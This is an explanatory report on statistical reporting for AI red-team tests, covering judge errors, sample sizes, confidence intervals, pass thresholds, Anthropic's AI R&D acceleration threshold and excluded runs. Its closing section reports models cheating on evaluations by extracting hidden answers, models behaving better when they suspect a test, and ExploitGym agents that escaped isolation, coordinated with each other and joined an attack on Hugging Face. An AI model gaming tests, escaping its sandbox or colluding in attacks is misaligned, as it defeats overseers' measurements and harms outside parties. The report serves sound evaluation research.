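The judge flagged 200 of Model A's 5,000 answers and 400 of Model B's. If the labelled samples are typical, about 204 of A's answers (4.1%) were harmful, which is 90% of the 200 flagged plus 0.5% of the other 4,800. For B the figure is about 192 (3.8%), which is 45% of the 400 flagged plus 0.25% of the other 4,600. Model A therefore no longer looks safer on a single attempt. The estimates depend partly on just three missed successes, so they don't show that B is safer either. The developer would also have to recount the goals reached in ten and fifty attempts, because the judge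 may have counted some of the nine on Model B only by misreading warnings.

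## Reporting sample sizes and uncertainty

Even with a perfect judge, luck could explain why attackers reached 4 of 100 goals on Model A and 8 of 100 on Model B. With another 100 goals, the two models might have tied or ranked in the opposite order. How likely that is depends on the size of the test, which readers need four counts to determine.

| Count | What a larger number helps to show | Models A and B |
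|---|---|---|
| Goals | Whether the result holds for other requests of the same kind | 100, the same for both |
| Attempts per goal | How often attacks on each goal succeed | 50 |
| Independent attackers | Whether other people would do as well | Six specialists, plus two public collections |
| Repeated runs | Whether the whole test gives the same answer twice | One |

A second run counts as independent only if the testers start from scratch. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes this to mean using a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first run.

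Kaur also gives an example of a developer mixing the counts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card did not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate the rate per answer, which a customer would probably care about more.

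### Why 1,000 attempts are not 1,000 trials

Suppose testers try 100 goals ten times each. If every attempt at a given goal has the same result, the 1,000 attempts are only as informative as one attempt per goal. If all the goals are equally vulnerable, they are as informative as 1,000 independent trials. Most tests fall between these two cases.

Survey statisticians measure this with the **design effect**, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Kish in 1965:

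design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of attempts per goal, and r is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between goals. The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 attempts across 100 goals are equivalent to about 182 independent attempts. More attempts at the same goals would hardly help, because with r = 0.5 the effective sample size for 100 goals cannot exceed 200.

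Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. Because answers to the same prompt were correlated (r = 0.258), the 2,400 were equivalent to 407 independent answers. Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly helps even less. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

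r can differ greatly between two models in the same test. In the longer disclosure, Model A's success rate rose steeply with more attempts, which fits an r of about 0.027, so its 5,000 attempts are equivalent to roughly 2,100 independent attempts. Model B's rate hardly rose, which implies an r of about 0.88, so its 5,000 attempts are equivalent to about 113.

Goals can form clusters too, as when testers write many from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and an r of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters beside the number of questions. Red-teamers should likewise publish the number of templates.

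Attempts on Models A and B also cluster by attack, because the testers used each of the 50 attacks on every goal. The effective sample sizes above therefore apply only to those 50 attacks. The sample for estimating how the models would fare against other new attacks is much smaller, at 20 attacks from six people.

### Four successes against eight

With one attempt per goal, the standard error of the difference between the two models is

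√(0.04 × 0.96/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) ≈ 0.033.

The approximate 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −2.6 to +10.6 percentage points. Model B could be much more vulnerable than Model A, or slightly less vulnerable. Using all 50 attempts per goal narrows the interval only to about −1.1 to +9.1, because Model B's extra attempts add little information.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian calculation of the probability that one model is better than another. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, 4 successes in 100 attempts against model A and 8 in 100 against model B give a probability of about 87% that A's true rate is lower. That is a reason to lean towards A if the models are otherwise equal, but it is weak support for a public claim that A is safer.

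**Power** is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. To detect a true 4% against a true 8% with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.04² ≈ 550

goals per model. Lower rates require many more. By Kaur's calculation, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model, and AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, would detect it only about 23% of the time.

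Testers can often manage with fewer goals if they use the same ones on both models. Some goals are easy to reach on any model and others are hard on all of them, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. The saving depends on how many goals attackers reach on both models:

| Reached on both | Reached only on A | Reached only on B | Goals needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (no relation between the models) | 3.7% | 7.7% | About 550 |
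| 2% | 2% | 6% | About 385 |
| 3% | 1% | 5% | About 290 |
| 4% | 0% | 4% | About 190 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard of general ability. For the median pair, the paired method needed 2.15 times fewer questions. Red-teamers may save less, since two models with different safety training can fail on quite different goals.

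A report should therefore give the number of goals reached on both models, on each one alone and on neither, because readers can't recover these from the two totals. In this case, though, the difference wouldn't be significant at the 5% level whatever the overlap. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that an exact paired test needs at least six disagreements to reach that level, even if all are in the same direction. If all four goals reached on A were among the eight reached on B, there would be only four disagreements, and the p-value would be 0.125. Any other overlap would give a higher p-value.

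Before running a test, testers should calculate the smallest difference it can reliably detect, and publish that figure. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents respect limits on their authority, has 45 paired scenarios. It reports that the smallest difference it can reliably detect is 18.5 percentage points if ten pairs disagree and 42.4 points if all 45 do. Readers then know that a finding of "no significant difference" on this benchmark does not rule out a large difference.

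### Small counts and zeros

The simplest 95% interval for a single success rate p is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on a normal approximation. It works badly when successes are rare. With no successes in 100 goals, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the testers had proved the model perfectly safe. With one, two or three successes, its lower limit is below zero.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower for smaller tests. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe but usually wider than necessary.

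| Successes in 100 goals | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.2% to 7.8% | 1.6% to 9.8% | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| 8 | 2.7% to 13.3% | 4.1% to 15.0% | 3.5% to 15.2% |

Miller recommends normal-approximation confidence intervals, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that they are fine for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Red-teamers have less reason to use them, because even in a test of 300 goals, an attack with a true success rate of 1% would succeed on only about three. Standard software calculates the Wilson interval just as easily.

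All three intervals assume independent trials. If testers made several attempts per goal, they can count one outcome for each goal or fit a model that allows for clustering, such as the beta-binomial. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials.

When there are no successes, a report should give an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of

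1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. No successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, and none in 300 with about 1%. When Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations of techniques, the upper limit was about 0.3%, and it applies only to combinations drawn in the same way from the same techniques.

A test that finds no failures is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through 520 independent prompts without a failure 59% of the time, compared with only 0.5% of the time at a true rate of 1 in 100. Even a test that finds one failure can be reassuring. If the only possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate, since the higher one would produce about five on average. Readers can't make these calculations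 from a phrase such as "no significant failures", so the report needs to give the exact number of successes and trials.

### These goals or all goals of this kind

An interval also depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes **benchmark accuracy**, a system's performance on the exact questions in a test, from **generalized accuracy**, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, published this guidance in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

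The same distinction applies to attack success rates. Fifty attempts per goal show quite precisely how often the 50 attacks succeed against Model B on these 100 goals. They show much less about fraud requests in general, because nearly all the successes come from nine goals, and another sample of 100 goals might have contained five or fifteen such goals.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks covering graduate-level science, varied reasoning tasks and multilingual knowledge. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they account for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common method of dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n gave intervals that were too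 wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Running each question several times made the intervals for generalized accuracy narrower.

Keller and colleagues also used generalized linear mixed models, which separate the difficulty of each question from the ability of each system. A simple version for red teaming would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = vulnerability of the model + ease of the goal,

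where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The analyst treats the ease of the goals as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates its spread from the data. On the science benchmark, this approach gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals.

It also revealed patterns that the averages concealed. A group of models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin questions, the models' performance varied less across repeated attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. Chemistry was the hardest subject in the science benchmark. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models, which should worry red-teamers who let experts label goals as easy or hard.

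*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that one model of this family can reproduce Miller's paired and clustered calculations and extend them to many systems. But it also describes a first attempt that used the wrong structure, a mistake that is easy to make with red-team data. The simple equation assumes that if a goal is easier on one system, it is easier on all of them. It would fit Models A and B badly, because A is slightly vulnerable on most goals while B nearly always fails on a few and never on the rest. NIST's worked results also concern correct answers, which are far more common than successful attacks. Mixed models are worth using in large tests, but a report should also publish their assumptions and the raw counts.

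No statistical model can make up for an unrepresentative set of goals. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The harmful prompts might still resemble real attacks, but no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

For Models A and B, the developer could add the following (with invented details):

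> We ran the test once. The 100 goals share no templates. On the first attempt at each goal, attackers reached 4 goals on Model A (95% Wilson interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and 8 on Model B (4.1% to 15.0%). They reached 3 goals on both models, 1 only on A and 5 only on B (exact paired test, p = 0.22). With this much overlap, a test of this size has only about a 20% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 4% and 8%. We calculated the intervals as if the judge's verdicts were all correct. They apply to fraud requests like those in our test set, attacked with the same 50 attacks.

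### Failures too rare to sample

Ordinary sampling can't measure very rare failures. Testers would need about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that happens once in 100,000. Several researchers have tried to estimate such rates from smaller tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each request's chance of producing a harmful answer, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extended it to predict the highest chance in a much larger set. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They are useful for deciding where to look harder, but too rough to certify a model as safe. The method also assumes that the later requests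 are of the same kind as the tested ones.

A second method predicts what happens when attackers try the same goals many more times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the goals' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If R(n) is the share of goals reached within n attempts, the share reached within a larger number N is about

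R(N) = 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where the analyst estimates α from the number of successes on each goal. If attackers reach half the goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.2, they should reach about 68% within 1,000. Predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100 per goal were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula implies that every goal falls eventually, so it can overstate the risk if some goals are truly out of reach. Like the best-of-K formula, it also ignores attackers who learn from their failures.

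*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied even rarer outputs, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Methods that work with the model's internal activity avoided this, but some tended to overestimate. The models had one to four layers and predicted single words or word fragments, a much simpler problem than estimating how often a commercial chatbot would help with fraud. A report that uses any of these methods should call the result a forecast and give the observed counts next to it.

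### When the attackers are people

Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because experts adapt to each answer. By this standard, most human red teams are very small samples. If six specialists work separately and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar specialists who would succeed is 39%. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 specialists to work separately and all fail. If the six shared their ideas, they are closer to one trial than to six, so the report must disclose whether they worked alone.

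Even a small team's failure to break a model can be informative if the team usually breaks unsafe models and rarely breaks acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the team breaks 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. Testers can estimate the 90% figure by having the team attack a model with a known weakness, but Kaur writes that developers almost never report such a check. The check could also overstate the team's ability to break the real target if that model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

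A report should describe cases without giving a rate when the denominator has no clear meaning. This happens when testers choose new goals as they go, stop once they find something interesting, or spend most of their time on areas where the model has already failed. Dividing successes by messages sent then mostly measures how the testers spent their time. A report should also avoid percentages when there are very few attackers. "Two of three specialists succeeded" is more useful than "67%", which encourages readers to compare it with other percentages even though its Wilson interval runs from 21% to 94%.

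For each case, the report should give the harm, the class of attack and the effort it took. It should also give the total number of testers and the hours they worked, including those who found nothing. Testers can repeat a successful attack, unchanged, in 50 new conversations to measure its success rate, so the developer can see whether the original success was a fluke.

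## Reporting thresholds and the decisions taken on them

Attackers reached 4 of 100 goals on Model A with one attempt each. To decide whether that is low enough for release, the developer has to compare it with a threshold. People use this word for three things:

- An **output threshold** determines whether a single answer counts as harmful.
- A **pass mark** is the success rate at which a system fails a test.
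- A **risk threshold** is the level of danger at which a developer's policy calls for action, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

A threshold for judging single answers is easy to confuse with a threshold for success rates. Timm and colleagues, for example, used 0.75 as the cut-off for judging single answers and 75% as the success rate at which a jailbreak counted as universal, so "a threshold of 75%" could mean either.

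A report should give each threshold's value, the reason for it, when and by whom it was set, and any later change. For the fraud test, the developer might disclose the following (the details are invented):

| | Output threshold | Pass mark | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Specific help with the fraud, beyond general information | 5% of goals on one attempt each | The model lets unskilled people commit frauds that now require an expert |
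| Reason | Investigators found vaguer answers useless | Slightly below the rate for the model now on sale | Banks could not absorb the extra cases |
| Set | 10 January, policy staff | 6 May, safety director | Last year, board |
| Later change | None | None | Reworded in March to exclude frauds that need no expertise |

Changing one threshold can change the result at another. If the developer also counted general information as harmful, and three more goals met that broader standard, Model A's rate would rise to 7% and it would fail with the same answers. The developer also has to specify how many attempts the pass mark covers, since attackers reached 31% of the goals on Model A within ten attempts. Finally, the developer has to state whether the pass mark applies before or after any correction for the judge's mistakes, because that correction lowered Model B's estimated rate per attempt from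 8% to 3.8%.

### One result, three verdicts

Model A's 4% result is below the 5% pass mark, but its 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, so whether the model passes depends on how the rule treats that uncertainty. The last two columns below assume that the goals are independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

| Rule | Successes allowed in 100 goals | Model A (4) | Model B (8) | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 8% |
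|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass only if the interval's upper limit is below 5% | 0 | Fails | Fails | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| Pass if the observed rate is below 5% | 0 to 4 | Passes | Fails | Over 99% | 9% |
| Fail only if the interval's lower limit is above 5% | 0 to 9 | Passes | Passes | Over 99% | 72% |

The upper-limit rule requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, whereas the lower-limit rule leaves it to somebody else to show that it isn't. A model with a true rate of 8% will usually pass under the lower-limit rule.

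The upper-limit rule is hard to pass with a small test. A model with a true rate of only 1% would fail a 100-goal test most of the time, and a developer whose observed rate stayed at 4% would need about 1,825 goals to pass. But the rule gives developers a reason to run larger tests, whereas the lower-limit rule gives them a reason to run smaller ones, since an observed rate of 10% fails with 100 goals and passes with 20. The upper-limit rule therefore seems the better choice for serious harms, while the observed rate may be good enough for minor, easily reversed harms. Readers can learn little from "Model A met our 5% threshold" unless the report states the rule.

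### What would rule a danger in or out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help make chemical or biological weapons. It covers question-and-answer benchmarks, but one of its requirements suits red teaming well. A report should state which score ranges would show that a dangerous ability is present ("rule in") or absent ("rule out"), explain why, and say whether the testers chose them before or after the run.

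In one worked example, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60% and the multiple-choice questions are probably easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the model needs further testing.

Such a range applies only to the version of the test it was set for. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models would therefore have been above a 50% cut-off in the first format and below it in the second.

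One harmful transcript is enough to show that a model can fail, but a statement that rules out a failure has to specify a minimum strength of attack, because a low success rate may only reflect weak attackers. For example, the developer of Models A and B could state in advance that it will consider casual fraudsters a minor threat if six specialists with 240 hours reach none of 100 goals on the first attempt.

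The statement has to predate the results because otherwise the developer can set a pass mark to fit them. A developer that sees 4% can choose a pass mark of 5%, and one that sees 8% can choose 10%. Each will have a plausible reason for its choice, and readers will learn nothing from the word "passed". In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the testers register the 60% mark with an outside body, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's word for the date. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave concrete conditions under which its conclusions would be wrong.

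### Are fixed thresholds premature?

Anthropic has argued against fixing tests too far ahead. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each risk threshold. Its reasons were that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that the most accurate tests change often. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin because the science was too immature to determine how large it should be.

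Later evidence partly supports this. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart, so a pass mark on those tests would be useless today.

The other worry is that developers will focus on doing well on the test and neglect the danger it is meant to measure. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and AI companies that tried several variants of a model to score better on particular benchmarks.

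Both objections are stronger against some thresholds than others. A risk threshold may have to last for years, so forbidding changes to it would be foolish. A pass mark for one test has to last only from a few days before the test until the decision, and the science is unlikely to change much in that time. If the mark turns out to be badly chosen, the developer can say so and report the result under both the old mark and the new one. Gaming is mainly a danger when the developer knows the goals and attacks in advance, and testers can keep those secret while publishing the pass mark. A known mark may still tempt a developer to stop work once the system barely passes, at 4.9% for example, which is another reason to publish the counts as well as the verdict.

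Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility also has a drawback, because without fixed tests, companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

A closely watched threshold decision in 2026 raised the same reporting questions as a red-team test, though it did not come from one. Anthropic's policy has a risk threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

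In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under 2 and a figure above 2 considered plausible. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but did not disclose how close it was to 2.

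METR then spent eleven weeks examining newer data at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This raises the same problem as Model A. Anthropic was just short of doubling by the central estimate, but had met the threshold under a cautious rule that treats it as met unless the interval excludes it. The policy's definition does not specify which rule applies. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the threshold had probably been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

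Anthropic announced its own decision in a securities filing on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the filing with two earlier versions. In the 2 November version, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the new one, it stated that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that the decision was not based on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

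Readers could compare the three filings and check them against the public policy, whose definition explicitly allows for expectations, but they could not check the forecast itself. Zinner points out that the filing does not say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not discuss them, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Even the 1.9 figure depends partly on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that with public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

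It is sensible for a company to act on an expectation of faster progress, because benchmarks show the acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for proof would act late. But nobody can check an expectation unless it includes a number and a date. Anthropic could publish a range for the acceleration it expects by a given month and later report how accurate the forecast was. If the figures are too sensitive to publish, it could file the forecast with an outside body.

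Anthropic had also revised the threshold's definition on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR's review covered. Under the new definition, steady or slowing overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The change log includes the date and a reason, which is good practice, but it does not include whether any model would have met the old definition. Nothing suggests that Anthropic made the change to avoid a finding. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them. The same two officers decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

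### What has to follow the number

Meeting a threshold used to have a more predictable consequence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's earlier policy as a binary trigger under which the company would stop training at a certain level of capability unless it could be certain of safety. In February 2026 it adopted more flexible responses, partly because competitors might not stop. After the November decision, it said that it was "evaluating the implications". When a policy gives a developer more freedom, the report needs to include more detail about what the developer did.

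For each fix, the report should name the class of weakness, what the developer changed (the model, a filter or the instructions) and the version that contains the change.

The report should state how many times the model was retested, apply the same pass rule as before, and again separate known attacks from new ones. Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 8% and it passes if the observed rate is below 5%. Each test on 100 fresh goals has a 9% chance of producing a pass by luck, so a developer that changes nothing and tests five times has a 38% chance of passing at least once. Readers also can't apply a pass rule to a retest figure reported without the number of cases, such as Anthropic's "over 99%" for Fable 5.

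Readers need to know who made the release decision, when, and with what conditions. McCaslin and colleagues also ask how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, because a team that receives them the night before a launch can do little with them. Decisions sometimes need correcting later. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retrospectively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon, though not above "low", after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filtering.

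If anyone objected to a decision, the report should give their role, the objection and how the developer settled it. Outside reviewers can publish their own objections. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR published both its original and updated reviews and listed the differences, so readers can see how its view changed.

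For Model A, the developer could write (again with invented details):

> On 6 May, six days before testing, our safety director set the pass rule for general release and lodged it with an outside auditor. The rule required the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate to be below 5%, with one attempt per goal. Model A failed because attackers reached 4 of 100 goals (upper limit 9.8%). Most of the successful attacks used false claims of authority, so we retrained the input filter (release 19). From 8 to 12 June we retested once, on 460 unused goals, with new attacks by three specialists who had not taken part before. They reached 10 goals (2.2%, interval 1.2% to 4.0%). The four attacks that had succeeded in the first test all failed. The director approved release on 22 June. One specialist objected that attackers still reached 19% of goals within ten attempts. The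 director accepted this risk because we suspend accounts after three blocked requests.

If the developer had required only an observed rate below 5%, Model A would have passed in May with the old filter. A customer that doesn't suspend accounts can see from the specialist's objection that the June result may not mean it is protected either.

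## Accounting for excluded and unreported runs

"4 of 100" covers only the goals the developer counted. Suppose the developer had planned to test 130 goals on Model A and dropped 30: 12 because of technical errors, 8 because the judge's verdict was unreadable, and 10 because staff later called the requests invalid. Each decision might be reasonable, but readers who see only "4 of 100" don't know that nearly a quarter of the planned goals were dropped.

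### From planned goals to counted goals

CONSORT's flow diagram, which follows patients through a clinical trial, needs little change for an AI test. For Model A it might look like this:

| Stage | Goals remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 130 | |
| Started | 130 | None |
| Completed | 118 | 12 technical errors |
| Judged | 110 | 8 unreadable verdicts |
| Counted | 100 | 10 called invalid |

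Staff called the ten goals invalid after the judge had ruled on them, so they could have known which exclusions would make Model A look better. Readers would have less reason to worry if staff had removed the same ten before testing began.

Model B needs its own diagram because the goals dropped for each model may differ. If 30 of the same 130 goals were dropped for each model, with no overlap, only 70 would be counted for both. When goals receive several attempts, the diagram should show the number of attempts too. Losing five of the 50 attempts at a goal turns best-of-50 into best-of-45, which can lower the success rate but not raise it.

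Readers can work out how much the missing goals might matter. If attackers reached s of c counted goals and m goals are missing, the rate for the full set must lie between

s / (c + m) and (s + m) / (c + m).

For Model A, counting all 30 missing goals as failed attacks gives a lower bound of 4/130, or 3.1%. Counting them all as successes gives an upper bound of 34/130, or 26.2%.

The upper bound is very pessimistic, so it helps to ask how many of the 30 would have to be successes to change a decision. Three successes would raise Model A's rate to 5.4%, above the developer's 5% pass mark. Seven would raise it to 8.5%, above Model B's reported rate. Small losses also matter when attacks rarely succeed. If the developer had lost only 4 goals out of 104, the bounds would still be 3.8% and 7.7%. Sampling error and the judge's mistakes add further uncertainty.

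### When leaving a run out is defensible

| Reason for the loss | When exclusion is defensible | Effect of exclusion on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical error | The fault had nothing to do with the request or the answer, and a rerun failed too | None if errors are random; too low if they mostly affect long, detailed answers |
| Timeout | Rarely; count it as a failed attack if real attackers face the same limit, and otherwise rerun it with more time | Usually too low, because elaborate attacks take longest |
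| Prompt later called invalid | A reviewer who has not seen the answers decides, and the goal is dropped for both models | Too low if staff review only successful attacks; too high if they review only failed ones |
| Output blocked by a filter | The filter is not part of the target system | Too high if the filter is part of the target, because a block is then a failed attack |
| Unreadable verdict | The answer itself is lost, so a person cannot judge it either | Too low if an AI judge tends to refuse to grade harmful answers |
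| Model recognised or gamed the test | The report also gives the rate with these runs included | Higher if the model behaved well because it suspected a test; lower if an automated attacker "won" by fooling the judge |
| Earlier model version | The report gives its result separately, as a different target system | Too low if the developer reports only the version that did best |
| Attack method dropped | Testers dropped it before the final test, using other goals | Too high if they dropped weak attacks; too low if they dropped strong ones as "unrealistic" |

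Excluding blocked outputs can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose the filter that customers receive had blocked 50 of the 96 failed attacks on Model A. A tester who excluded those attacks would report 4 successes in 50 goals, or 8%, instead of 4 in 100, or 4%, and Model A's apparent lead over Model B would disappear.

Reruns can also introduce bias. Rerunning only failed attacks gives the attacker extra attempts, while rerunning only successful attacks and dropping those that don't succeed again makes the model look safer. The rule for reruns should therefore depend on the type of error, not on whether the attack succeeded.

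Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends deciding in advance whether to exclude, retry or separately classify malformed, refused and filtered outputs, because researchers can otherwise choose whichever treatment gives the result they want. *IatroBench* (2026), which tested whether language models leave out important medical information, shows that such choices can matter. The researchers had planned to exclude empty answers and average the scores for each scenario. Instead, they analysed individual answers and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a harm score of 4. Under the original plan, the result for GPT-5.2 would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.08), though those for the other five models would. Either treatment is arguable, since a patient who gets no answer gets no help. The researchers published a table of their departures from the plan, so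 readers can judge the choice.

### Runs that the model spoiled

An AI model can also interfere with a test, and then there may be no good way to count the run. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is roughly how long a software task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

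| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR published all three figures, so readers can see why it didn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

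A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main aim was apparently to learn how the benchmark was scored.

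Deleting these runs would have made the remaining sample unrepresentative, because agents usually started looking for ways to cheat after receiving a task that was impossible to complete as intended. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible in this sense. If those tasks stay in the total, an agent that solves every solvable task without cheating can score only 60–70%. Keeping the runs would also be misleading, because runs in which agents share information are not independent trials.

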